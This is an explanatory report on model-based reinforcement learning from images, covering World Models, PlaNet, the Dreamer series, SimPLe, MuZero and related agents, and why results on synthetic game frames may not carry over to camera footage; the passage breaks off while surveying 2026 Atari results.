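# Model-based reinforcement learning from images, and why success on synthetic frames often fails to carry over to real video

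## What does it mean to learn a model of the world from images?

In model-based reinforcement learning from images, a program learns to predict how the picture on its screen or camera will change when it acts, and uses those predictions to decide what to do. Researchers developed these methods mostly on video games and simulated robots, where they do very well. It is less clear whether they also work on video of the physical world, and the answer depends largely on how success is defined.

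In reinforcement learning, an *agent* learns by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes this as a loop between the agent and an *environment*. At each time step the agent picks an *action* (steer left, fire, bend a joint), the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation and a numerical *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from the information it has, and the aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86.

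What the agent sees is an *observation*, here an image. The *state* is something else: the full set of facts that determines what can happen next. One frame of a game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Murphy's example is a maze, where a picture of a door could come from many different places, each of which may call for a different action. The standard way to write this down is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, takes as the starting point for any useful definition of a world model. It has seven parts:

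(S, A, X, P, O, R, γ)

S, A and X are the sets of possible states, actions and observations. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s turns into state s′ after action a. O(x | s) is the probability of seeing image x when the state is s. R gives the reward, and γ is again the discount factor. The agent never sees s, so it must work out which states are probable from the images so far and its own past actions. In principle it could keep a probability for every possible state and update these by Bayes' rule, but Murphy calls that computation, and the accompanying search for the best policy, "wildly intractable". In practice a neural network instead learns a compact summary of the past images and actions.

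### With a model and without one

A *model-free* agent adjusts its policy directly from the rewards it has received, and doesn't need to learn what the next image will look like. A *model-based* agent also learns a *world model*, which predicts how the environment changes in response to actions, and often the reward too. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note that reinforcement-learning researchers often use the term to mean just a learned transition function and a reward predictor, while elsewhere in AI it can cover any general-purpose simulator. This report uses the narrower sense. Such a model is appealing because collecting real experience takes time and, on a robot, wears out hardware, whereas a learned model can generate as much practice as computing time allows.

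An agent can use such a model in two main ways. In *decision-time planning*, the agent tries out candidate action sequences in the model before acting, takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. One common search procedure draws a batch of random sequences, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, draws a new batch near them, and repeats. In *background planning*, the agent trains a policy on *imagined rollouts*, which are sequences of future states that the model predicts without any interaction with the environment. The trained policy then chooses actions without planning ahead. The latent-model agent PlaNet uses decision-time planning, and its successor Dreamer uses background planning.

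The usual argument for background planning is that decision-time planning is slow, because it searches before every move. In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) concluded that background planning does better when the classical versions of the two methods are compared, but that modern versions of decision-time planning can match or beat it. Both methods are affected by errors in the model.

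### From lookup tables to latent states

The idea of practising inside a learned model is older than deep learning. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) introduced Dyna, a family of agents that learned alternately from the world and from their own model of it. In the simplest version, the model is a lookup table. After each real step, the agent records which state and reward followed, then replays some remembered steps and learns from those too. A table doesn't work for images because the agent will hardly ever see exactly the same one twice. *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh et al., 2015) used a neural network that took in recent Atari frames and a joystick action and generated the whole next frame. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) instead predicted a compressed code for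 each frame, and trained a game-playing policy entirely inside the learned model. It revived a controller-and-model design that Schmidhuber had proposed in 1990.

Predicting whole frames takes a lot of computation. An Atari frame has 210 × 160 pixels in three colours, so the network has to produce 100,800 numbers per step. To predict 100 steps ahead, it must do this 100 times, using each prediction as input for the next. Oh and colleagues trained on about 500,000 frames per game and got reasonable video for 30 to 500 steps, depending on the game. To test whether the predictions were useful, they had DQN, a model-free Atari player trained on real frames, play using only predicted frames. When they reset the prediction to the true frames every few steps, scores stayed very close to normal. With 100 steps between resets, scores were still much better than random play in three of the five games.

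The network's training penalty was the squared error over all the pixels, which measures how much of the picture is wrong but not whether the wrong part matters. The network had trouble with small objects, such as the bullets in Space Invaders. A bullet of ten pixels, say, covers 0.03% of the frame, so leaving it out barely increases the penalty, although a bullet can end the game. In another case, one version of the network misplaced a moving character by a pixel or two. The character in the game had reached a crossroads and turned upward, but in the prediction it was still in the corridor, where it could not turn, so it carried on to the right. A few steps later, the predicted video no longer resembled the real one.

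Models usually compress the images received so far into a vector called a *latent state*. An *encoder* network turns images into this vector, and a *latent dynamics model* predicts the next vector instead of the next image. Many systems also have a *decoder*, which turns the vector back into an image. During training, the *reconstruction loss* penalizes errors in the decoder's pixels, which pushes the encoder to retain information about the images. The agent can leave the decoder off when it is only predicting future latent states.

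Ha and Schmidhuber built their world model from three parts. V, an encoder and decoder, compresses each 64 × 64 colour frame from 12,288 numbers to a code of 32, or 64 for the game Doom. M is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. It takes the current code, the action and its own memory, and outputs a probability distribution over the next code. It predicts a distribution because a monster may or may not shoot, and an average of the two outcomes would match neither. C, the controller, is a single linear layer that maps the code and M's memory to an action.

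Their first test was CarRacing, a top-down driving game with a new track for each attempt. They recorded 10,000 attempts by an agent acting at random, trained V and then M on the recordings, and then tuned the controller's 867 parameters by evolutionary search, using rewards from the actual game. The full agent averaged 906 ± 21 over 100 tracks. The game counts as solved at 900, and the best score on the public leaderboard had been 838. Without M, the average fell to 632 ± 251, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. A slightly larger controller, still without M, raised the average to 788. M's memory therefore improved the driving considerably, even though the agent never used it to plan ahead.

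The Doom experiment went further by training the controller only on imagined rollouts, which was possible because M also learned to predict when the player dies. The player has to dodge fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. An average above 750 counts as solving the task. In early attempts, the controller found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from ever shooting or put out fireballs as they formed. These tricks worked only because M's predictions differed from the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by raising M's *temperature*, which makes its predictions more random and its mistakes harder to exploit.

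| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 in the game. At the two lowest temperatures, the policies scored nearly perfectly inside the model but slightly worse than random play in the game. At a temperature of 1.15, the policy beat the leaderboard's best score of 820, though its scores varied widely. Finding the best temperature requires testing the policies in the game, because their scores inside the model don't show which one is best.

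V learned to compress frames without any information about the task. It reproduced the irrelevant brick pattern on Doom's side walls but failed to reproduce road tiles that the driver needs in CarRacing. Ha and Schmidhuber suggested training V together with a model that predicts reward, though they accepted that such a V might be hard to reuse for another task. Shrinking the image beforehand can also remove details the task requires. Hu's (2022) thesis on autonomous driving, *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, shows a driving scene at several resolutions, and the red traffic light almost disappears at the lower ones.

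### Three kinds of picture

A program rendered every image in the Atari, CarRacing and Doom experiments. Oh and colleagues described Atari frames in their abstract as "not composed of natural scenes". Images that a game or simulator renders are *synthetic frames*, and video that a physical camera records is *camera footage*. *Composited video* combines the two by using recorded natural video as the background of a simulated task. The simulator still produces the robot, the physics and the reward, and the agent's actions have no effect on the background. Composited video is convenient for laboratory tests because an experimenter can change the scenery without changing the task. But it is an imperfect substitute for camera footage, because a real camera also films the robot and the objects it handles.

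Models also differ in how much of the world they are meant to cover. An *instance-level model* fits only one particular environment, such as one game, scene, camera or object. Ha and Schmidhuber trained models of this kind, with one V and M for CarRacing and another pair for Doom. The boundary is a little blurry, because CarRacing generates new tracks, and a model that works on all of them has generalized to some extent. But every track has the same car, drawing style and overhead view. Murphy distinguishes generalizing across the states of a single environment from generalizing across environments, and a model can be excellent at the first without having been trained for the second.

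### What "does not transfer" can mean

The complaint that these methods fail to carry over to real video combines three different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim that success on synthetic frames fails to carry over to real video may be about the *algorithm*. The test is then to train the same code from scratch on camera footage and see whether the result is good. If it fails, something in the algorithm is at fault, perhaps the reconstruction loss or the size of the latent state. It doesn't matter that this training uses no synthetic frames.

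The claim that success on synthetic frames does not carry over to real video may be about the *learned weights*, meaning that an encoder and dynamics model trained on synthetic frames fail when given camera footage. For an instance-level model, this failure is almost certain. V was trained only on CarRacing screenshots, so there is no reason to expect it to encode a street usefully. Its failure would not show that the same network could not learn to do so from street video.

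It may also be about *behaviour*, as when a policy trained in simulation controls a physical robot and the robot drops a cup. The images may not be the cause. Friction, motor delays and the weight of the cup also differ between the simulator and the real world, and any of these can make an agent fail even if it perceives the scene correctly.

In the Doom experiment, the policy moved from a learned copy of Doom to Doom itself, so the frames were synthetic on both sides and the result does not belong under this last heading. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) correctly describes the controller as one that "transfers zero-shot to the real environment", but the real environment here is the game. Ha and Schmidhuber hoped that world models would help carry policies into the physical world, but did not test this. From here on, this report treats each experiment as evidence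 about what it tested, whether that was the algorithm, the weights or the behaviour.

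## How does a latent dynamics model learn from pixels?

In Ha and Schmidhuber's world model, V finished learning to compress frames before M began learning to predict the codes, so V was not trained to produce codes that were easy to predict. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, which learns compression and prediction together. PlaNet is built around a latent dynamics model called the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Dreamer versions 1 to 3 use modified versions of the RSSM.

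### One time step of the RSSM

The RSSM splits the latent state into two vectors. The *deterministic state* hₜ comes from a recurrent network, which always gives the same output for the same inputs. The model draws the *stochastic state* zₜ at random from a probability distribution. With xₜ for the image, aₜ for the action and rₜ for the reward, and ∼ meaning "drawn from", one time step consists of five calculations:

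- Deterministic state: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Prior, before the image: ẑₜ ∼ p(zₜ | hₜ)
- Posterior, after the image: zₜ ∼ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- Decoder: x̂ₜ ∼ p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Reward head: r̂ₜ ∼ p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

In one of PlaNet's test tasks, the agent has to swing a pole upright by sliding the cart it hangs from. The recurrent network first computes hₜ from the previous latent state and the last push on the cart. Another network uses hₜ alone to output the *prior*, a forecast of zₜ that gives a mean and a standard deviation for each of its numbers. The encoder then combines the new image with hₜ to output the *posterior*, a corrected mean and standard deviation for each number. The model samples zₜ from the posterior. The decoder uses hₜ and zₜ to reconstruct the image, and the reward head uses them to predict the reward. The camera in this task doesn't move, so the cart can slide out of the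 picture. When it does, the model has to rely on what hₜ has retained from earlier steps to estimate where the cart is.

In PlaNet, the image has 12,288 numbers, hₜ is the output of a recurrent network with 200 units, and zₜ has 30 numbers. Information from a new image can reach the rest of the model only through those 30 randomly sampled numbers. The model is designed this way because if the recurrent network received the image directly, the decoder could copy the picture from hₜ, and the model could reconstruct images well without learning to predict anything.

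According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hₜ carries memory and zₜ captures uncertainty. Hafner and colleagues tested whether PlaNet needs both by training versions with only one of them. A purely stochastic model has trouble retaining information for long because it adds fresh noise at every step. In theory it could learn to set some of the noise to zero, but training may not find that solution. The purely deterministic version did even worse, and the agent did not learn at all. Such a model can predict only one future for each sequence of actions, which makes its mistakes easy for a planner to exploit, much as the controller in the Doom experiment exploited M at low temperatures. Hafner and colleagues suggested that the noise may provide a safety margin, since a plan has to work under slightly different predictions.

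While the agent is acting, it receives an image at every step and uses the posterior. When it plans, it has no future images, so it draws zₜ from the prior, feeds the draw and the next candidate action into the recurrent network, and repeats, without running the encoder or decoder. To test whether these latent states describe the physical situation, Hafner and colleagues froze a trained PlaNet model and trained small networks to predict the simulator's true positions and velocities from its latent states. The latent states contained most of that information, and the model predicted it accurately beyond the planning horizon.

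### The training objective

Training should make the model assign a high probability to the images and rewards that the agent recorded, given the actions it took. Write x, r, a and z for whole sequences of images, rewards, actions and stochastic states. The quantity to maximize is the log-likelihood:

ln p(x, r | a) = ln ∫ p(x, r, z | a) dz

The integral covers every possible sequence of stochastic states. PlaNet trains on sequences of 50 steps with 30 numbers in each zₜ, so the integral has 1,500 dimensions, and no computer can evaluate it directly. But most of those sequences have nothing to do with the recorded images, and the encoder's posterior q concentrates on the ones that do. Multiplying and dividing by q turns the integral into an average, E, over sequences drawn from the encoder:

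ln p(x, r | a) = ln E[ p(x, r, z | a) / q(z | x, a) ]

Jensen's inequality now applies. The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 1 and 4, the logarithm of the average is ln 2.5 = 0.92, while the average of the logarithms is 0.69. Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives a lower bound:

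ln p(x, r | a) ≥ E[ ln p(x, r, z | a) − ln q(z | x, a) ]

Both p and q are products over time steps. At each step, p contributes the prior, the decoder and the reward head, and q contributes the posterior. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the bound breaks up into one group of terms per step:

ln p(x, r | a) ≥ Σₜ E[ ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − KL( q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ) ]

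Training raises the right-hand side. The bound equals the true log-likelihood when q matches the exact distribution of z given the recorded data, so a better encoder also tightens the bound.

The image term, ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ), is the reconstruction loss with its sign reversed. For each colour value of each pixel, PlaNet's decoder outputs the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed variance of 1, so −ln p equals half the squared error plus a constant. Maximizing this term trains the latent state to contain the information the decoder needs to reconstruct the frame.

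The reward term works the same way, except that the model predicts a single number, the reward. This trains the model to keep information in the latent state that helps predict the reward, such as the angle of the pole.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior. It is zero when they are identical, meaning the image added nothing to the forecast. Training can reduce it by moving the prior towards the posterior, which improves the forecasts and is how the model learns the dynamics. Training can also move the posterior towards the prior, which discourages the encoder from storing details that the model could not have predicted. *Dream to Control* (Hafner et al., 2019), the paper that introduced Dreamer, describes the KL term as a limit on how much information the model takes from each image. Because the term penalizes taking information from the current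 image, the model does better if it reconstructs as much as possible from what it already remembers. That encourages it to keep useful information for many steps.

### A worked KL term

Suppose zₜ is a single number. From hₜ, the model forecasts a mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 1.0. After the image arrives, the encoder outputs a mean of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. For two bell curves, with μ and σ for the posterior and μ′ and σ′ for the prior, the divergence is:

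KL = ln(σ′/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ′)²) / (2σ′²) − ½

= ln 2 + (0.25 + 0.04) / 2 − 0.5

≈ 0.34 nats

A *nat* is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The shift in the mean accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.34 nats. The rest comes from the smaller standard deviation, because the image made the model's estimate more precise than its forecast.

If the KL term is too strong, the encoder can minimize it by ignoring the image. The posterior then equals the prior and the KL is zero, but the latent state contains no new information. *Free bits* reduce this risk by setting a minimum penalty. With a minimum of one nat, the penalty becomes max(1, 0.34) = 1. Small changes to the encoder or the prior don't change this value, so the term contributes no gradient to either. The encoder could move its mean from 1.0 to about 1.97 before the KL exceeded one nat and the penalty rose. Until then, training concentrates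 on the image and the reward.

The floor applies to the total for all of zₜ. PlaNet and the first Dreamer used a floor of three nats, and DreamerV3 uses one. If each of the 30 numbers in PlaNet's zₜ contributed 0.34 nats, the total would be about 10 nats, and the floor would have no effect.

The objective's KL term compares forecast and correction only one step ahead, while planning chains many forecasts together. This mismatch would not matter if one-step forecasts were perfect, but real models make errors. The PlaNet paper proposed *latent overshooting*, which also trains forecasts made several steps in advance. It helped some of the other latent models that Hafner and colleagues tried but slightly reduced the RSSM's performance, so the final PlaNet agent leaves it out.

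### PlaNet searches before every action

PlaNet has no policy network. It plans each action by repeated sampling, a search known as the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Give each of the next 12 actions a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Draw 1,000 sequences of 12 actions from these curves.
3. For each sequence, run the RSSM forward from the current latent state and add up the predicted rewards.
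4. Keep the 100 sequences with the highest totals, and fit new bell curves to them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds, then take the mean of the first action's curve.

After taking that action and receiving the next image, PlaNet discards the plan and starts again from step 1. This makes it less likely to get stuck on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best available.

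Each decision requires 10 × 1,000 × 12 = 120,000 predicted latent states. The reward head takes the latent state as input, so the planner never has to decode an image. Decoding every predicted state would produce about 1.5 billion colour values before each action. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020), a separate comparison of model designs, names the speed of planning without decoding as PlaNet's main advantage.

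The data and the model improve together. PlaNet begins with five episodes of random actions, then records another episode after every 100 training updates, choosing actions by planning with the partly trained model and adding a little noise. Hafner and colleagues compared this with a version that collected only random episodes. Collecting data by planning helped on all six tasks, and three of them (the cart and pole, a finger that spins an object, and a walking robot) could not be learned without it. Random actions rarely make a robot walk, so random episodes contain hardly any data about walking.

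The search also has to be iterative. PlaNet did worse on every task when it took the best of 1,000 random action sequences without refining them.

PlaNet plans 12 actions ahead and ignores rewards beyond that. It repeats each action for two to eight simulator steps, depending on the task, so a plan covers 24 to 96 steps. Longer plans are not necessarily better. Hafner and colleagues tested this on a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, letting the planner use the true simulator instead of the learned model. Plans of six actions were too short and about eight worked best, but much longer plans lowered the score. The simulator makes no prediction errors, so the lower scores came from the search, which had more possible sequences to cover.

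### Dreamer trains a policy on imagined rollouts

Dreamer keeps the RSSM but replaces the search with two small networks. The *actor* is the policy, which takes a latent state and outputs a distribution over actions. The *critic* takes a latent state and estimates the discounted sum of future rewards if the actor continues from there. This estimate lets Dreamer account for rewards beyond the end of an imagined rollout.

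Training alternates between the world model and these two networks. Dreamer draws 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps each, updates the RSSM on them, and keeps the resulting 2,500 latent states. From each one it starts an imagined rollout of 15 steps, with the actor choosing the actions and the prior supplying the next states. It then calculates a target called the *λ-return*, here written Gₜ, for every state along the way. In its recursive form:

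Gₜ = rₜ + γ[ (1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λGₜ₊₁ ]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate for the next state, and γ is the discount factor. At the last imagined state, G equals the critic's estimate. λ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much the target relies on the critic. With λ = 0, the target uses one predicted reward and then the critic's estimate. With λ = 1, it uses all the predicted rewards in the rollout and the critic's estimate only at the end. A low λ makes the target more sensitive to any errors in the critic, while a high λ makes it noisier because it relies more on long rollouts. Dreamer uses λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99.

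For example, a rollout with three states might have predicted rewards of 0 and then 1, with critic estimates of 0.5 for the second state and 2 for the third.

G₃ = 2

G₂ = 1 + 0.99 × (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 2) = 2.98

G₁ = 0 + 0.99 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 2.98) ≈ 2.83

The critic's estimate for the second state was 0.5, but the estimate from the rollout is 2.98, so training moves the critic's value towards 2.98. The actor is trained to maximize these returns.

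In the first Dreamer, the whole rollout is a chain of neural networks, so calculus can determine how a small change in an imagined action would alter the later states, their predicted rewards and hence G. Dreamer uses this information to adjust the actor in the direction that raises G. An agent cannot get the same information from a real environment, where it observes only what followed from the action it took.

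Adding a critic clearly improved results. Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer with a version that had an actor but no critic, and with PlaNet's search, both of which considered only near-term rewards. These alternatives could control a walking robot, where good actions are rewarded quickly, but struggled with a hopping robot and a two-link arm that has to swing itself upright, which require longer preparation. Dreamer's results also depended less on the length of the rollout. Training took about three hours per million simulator steps, compared with 11 for PlaNet. To choose an action, Dreamer runs the encoder, the recurrent network and the actor once each, whereas PlaNet makes 120,000 predictions.

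### What DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 changed

The first Dreamer worked best on simulated robots with continuous controls. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) presented a second version that reached human-level scores on Atari games. Its most visible change is that the stochastic state zₜ consists of 32 *categorical* variables, each taking one of 32 values, instead of 30 numbers drawn from bell curves. Each variable carries at most five bits, so zₜ can add at most 160 bits of information per step.

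Categorical variables may help because games often have sharply different outcomes. When the player goes through a door, the next screen may show one of several rooms. A single bell curve covering two possible rooms puts much of its probability between them, where neither room lies, while a categorical variable can give each room its own class. Hafner and colleagues offered this as one of four explanations and did not know which was correct. In their tests, categorical variables did better than bell curves on 42 of 55 games, worse on eight, and about the same on five.

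Categorical variables are hard to train because a small change in the network's output usually leaves the chosen class unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. DreamerV2 gets around this with *straight-through gradients*. The model uses the sampled class when it makes predictions, but calculates its weight updates as if it had used the class probabilities. The resulting gradients are slightly biased but work well enough to train the model.

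DreamerV2 also introduced *KL balancing*. In the worked example, the encoder could cut the penalty from 0.34 to 0.02 nats by widening its standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.0, but it would lose most of its information about the image. If the prior instead narrowed its standard deviation to 0.5, the penalty would fall to 0.08 nats and the encoder would keep that information. The plain objective weights both changes equally, so early in training, when the forecasts are poor, it can pull good encodings towards bad predictions. KL balancing gives the prior's update a weight of 0.8 and the encoder's a weight of 0.2, so most of the adjustment is made to the forecast. It improved the scores on 44 of the 55 games and lowered them on six.

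DreamerV2 also changes how the actor is trained for Atari. It uses Reinforce, which raises the probability of imagined actions whose return exceeded the critic's estimate and lowers it for those that fell short. Passing gradients back through the world model still worked better on simulated robots. Over a full training run on one game, the agent received 50 million real inputs and learned from 468 billion imagined latent states, more than 9,000 for each real input.

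DreamerV2 users still had to tune it for each kind of task. For example, the weight on the KL term was 0.1 for Atari and 1.0 for continuous control. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) set out to remove that tuning with DreamerV3. The version published in *Nature* in 2025, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, reports results on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration.

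Hafner and colleagues' explanation of why the KL weight needed tuning is directly relevant to natural video. Detailed 3D scenes contain a lot that is irrelevant to control, so a strong KL term helps by simplifying the latent state. In a game with a still background, a few pixels may decide the outcome, and a strong KL term can keep them out of the latent state. DreamerV3 compromises by splitting the KL into two penalties, each with a floor of one nat. The penalty that trains the prior has a weight of 1, and the one that trains the encoder has a weight of 0.1. This combination worked across all the benchmarks that Hafner and colleagues tried, but every benchmark with images used synthetic frames.

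The other changes mostly deal with differences in scale. One game may award a point at a time and another thousands, and a squared-error loss that suits the first can make training unstable on the second. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a function called *symlog*:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

The symlog function turns 1,000 into 6.9 but leaves 0.1 almost unchanged, at 0.095, and it also handles negative numbers. DreamerV3 applies it to inputs given as lists of numbers, such as joint angles. For rewards and the critic's estimates, the network distributes probability over bins whose spacing grows exponentially in both directions from zero, and predicts the probability-weighted average of the bins' positions. The training loss depends on the probabilities, not the size of the rewards, so large rewards do not cause disruptively large updates.

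The scale of returns also affects the actor, whose training includes a small bonus for keeping its choices varied to encourage exploration. This bonus becomes negligible when returns run into the thousands and dominates when they are tiny. DreamerV3 therefore divides returns by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, but only when that range exceeds 1. Otherwise, the division would scale up very small returns and magnify noise when the agent has not yet found any reward.

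DreamerV3 also prevents sudden jumps in the KL by mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical distribution. Without this, the KL would be infinite if the prior gave zero probability to a class that the encoder gave a nonzero probability. With the default 64 classes, each class keeps a probability of at least about 0.00016, and the KL for one variable cannot exceed about 8.8 nats.

When Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, average performance fell each time, and fell most without the KL changes. Each technique mattered a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The single configuration kept learning rates, loss weights and rollout length the same everywhere, but the amount of training per environment step varied between benchmarks, and the simulated-robot tasks used a 12-million-parameter model where the others used 200 million.

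### What the reconstruction term rewards

PlaNet and Dreamer can choose actions without the decoder, but they depend heavily on it during training. In the DreamerV2 experiments, Hafner and colleagues stopped the image loss from shaping the latent state, leaving only the reward, end-of-episode and KL terms. Scores fell on 51 of 55 games, and the median dropped almost to the level of random play. Stopping the reward loss instead lowered scores on 22 games and raised them on 15. The actor and critic do not shape DreamerV2's latent state, because the world model stays fixed while they learn. The latent state therefore mostly retains information that helps reconstruct the screen. DreamerV3 also relies mainly on reconstruction.

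In PlaNet's loss, small errors across an image can outweigh a large error in the reward. PlaNet uses a variance of 1 for the reward and for each of the image's 12,288 colour values, so an error of a given size adds the same penalty in any of them. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and the decoder is off by 0.1 everywhere in half of the image. The penalty is 6,144 × 0.1² / 2, or about 31 nats, whereas predicting a reward of 0 when the true reward is 1 adds half a nat.

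Models can also fail to capture small objects, as happened with the bullets in Oh and colleagues' Space Invaders predictions. DreamerV2 did poorly at Video Pinball, where the ball occupies a single pixel, and Hafner and colleagues suspected that the reconstruction loss provided too weak a training signal for the model to represent it. Learning by reconstruction can still work on this game. DreamerV3 also uses it, with a model about nine times larger than DreamerV2's, and scored 940,631, compared with 775,304 for MuZero, which does not reconstruct images.

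The reconstruction term rewards the latent state for keeping anything that helps redraw the image, whether or not the agent needs it to act. The KL term limits what the latent state retains, but it penalizes information for being unpredictable, regardless of its relevance. In PlaNet's objective, once the KL is above its floor, storing a detail improves the objective if it reduces the image penalty by more nats than it adds to the KL. A large moving pattern behind the robot can easily meet that condition. Li (2026) argues in *Contrastive World Models* that such irrelevant information can dominate the objective in visually complex scenes.

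## What have these methods achieved on games and simulators?

PlaNet and Dreamer have worked very well on games and simulated robots, and so have several methods that learn in other ways.

Researchers usually report Atari results as a *human-normalized score*, which *JEDI* (2026), a paper on a recent world model, defines as:

(agent's score − random play) / (human score − random play)

Scores are normalized so that random play gets 0% and the human reference player gets 100%. The mean over many games can be misleading because a few very high scores can pull it far above the median, so it helps to see both. With two hours of practice, DreamerV3 scores 8,171 in Krull, where random play gets 1,598 and the human 2,666, so its normalized score is 615%. In Seaquest it scores 962 against the human's 42,055, for a normalized score of 2%.

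### Learning Atari in two hours

World models were slow to become competitive on Atari. In *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) quoted a 2018 survey that had found "no clear demonstration of successful planning with a learned model" on these games. Their agent, SimPLe, was limited to 100,000 actions per game, which is about two hours of play at four frames per action. This test on 26 games became a standard benchmark called Atari 100k.

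SimPLe predicts whole frames, as Oh and colleagues' network did. It takes the last four frames and an action, and outputs the next frame and the reward. The agent plays 6,400 steps of the actual game, updates the model, trains its policy inside the model, and repeats this 15 times. Imagined games restart from a recorded frame about every 50 steps, before errors build up too far. In total, the policy trains on 15.2 million imagined steps, roughly 150 for each real one.

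Kaiser and colleagues stopped penalizing a pixel once the network gave more than 97% probability to the correct colour, and found this kind of clipping crucial. They suspected that without it, large areas of background dominate training at the expense of small objects such as the ball in Pong.

SimPLe beat a tuned version of Rainbow, a leading model-free agent, on almost all the games. On more than half of them, Rainbow needed at least twice as much experience to reach the same score. After other researchers retuned Rainbow for small amounts of experience, it beat SimPLe on 13 of the 26 games. Later methods have surpassed SimPLe's human-normalized scores, which had a mean of 33% and a median of 13%.

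### Agents that never redraw the screen

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, objected that reconstruction spends most of a model's capacity on detail that may be irrelevant. Their agent, MuZero, has no decoder. It consists of three functions:

- Representation: s⁰ = h(recent observations)
- Dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
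- Prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The first turns images into a latent state s⁰. The second takes a latent state and a candidate action, and gives the next latent state and a predicted reward. The third outputs a policy p and a value v, which estimates future reward. During training, MuZero unrolls the model for K = 5 steps along a recorded sequence of actions and minimizes:

Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

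Each ℓ measures the error between a target and a prediction. The targets are the reward u the agent received, an estimate z of the later rewards (in board games, the final result), and the action probabilities π from a search. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. No term measures error in predicting the image, so training doesn't push the encoder to keep details that never affect the score, such as a cloud drifting across the screen.

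MuZero plans with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and mostly explores the promising branches. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The policy learns to imitate the search, which improves later searches.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero had to learn them. On 57 Atari games, MuZero reached a median human-normalized score of 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier agent, which was model-free. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, equal to more than ten years of continuous play. A version that reuses old data more thoroughly scored 731% with 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play.

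It is less clear how much looking ahead contributed to MuZero's Atari result. More search helped a lot at Go but only slightly on Atari, where scores levelled off at about 100 simulations and MuZero still played well with just one. However, when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the same network a model-free objective and no search, it learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and reached a much lower score. They suspect that search helps by providing better training targets.

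*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) adapted MuZero to the two-hour budget. The resulting agent, EfficientZero, is also trained to make its predicted latent state match the one the encoder produces from the next frame, which gives the network something to learn from even when there is no reward. EfficientZero had a mean of 190% and a median of 116%, and was the first agent to beat the human reference on both measures with two hours of data. It still lost to the human on 12 of the 26 games. In the DreamerV3 paper, Hafner and colleagues caution that EfficientZero used altered game settings, including early resets that make the data more varied, so its scores are hard to compare with those of other agents.

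TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2023, applies similar training signals to continuous control. It also has no decoder, and it learns latent states that predict rewards, values and the next latent state. It chooses actions by searching a few steps ahead and using its value estimate for everything after that. One configuration worked on 104 simulated tasks, but the inputs were mainly joint positions and velocities, so these results are weaker evidence about learning from images.

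### Where the two-hour test stands in 2026

DIAMOND (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) returns to predicting pixels. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by recent frames and actions, to produce a new frame. Alonso and colleagues argued that compressing frames into discrete codes can lose visual details that matter for play. Their agent trained entirely on generated frames and reached a mean human-normalized score of 146%. JEDI moves the diffusion into a latent space that the model learns at the same time.

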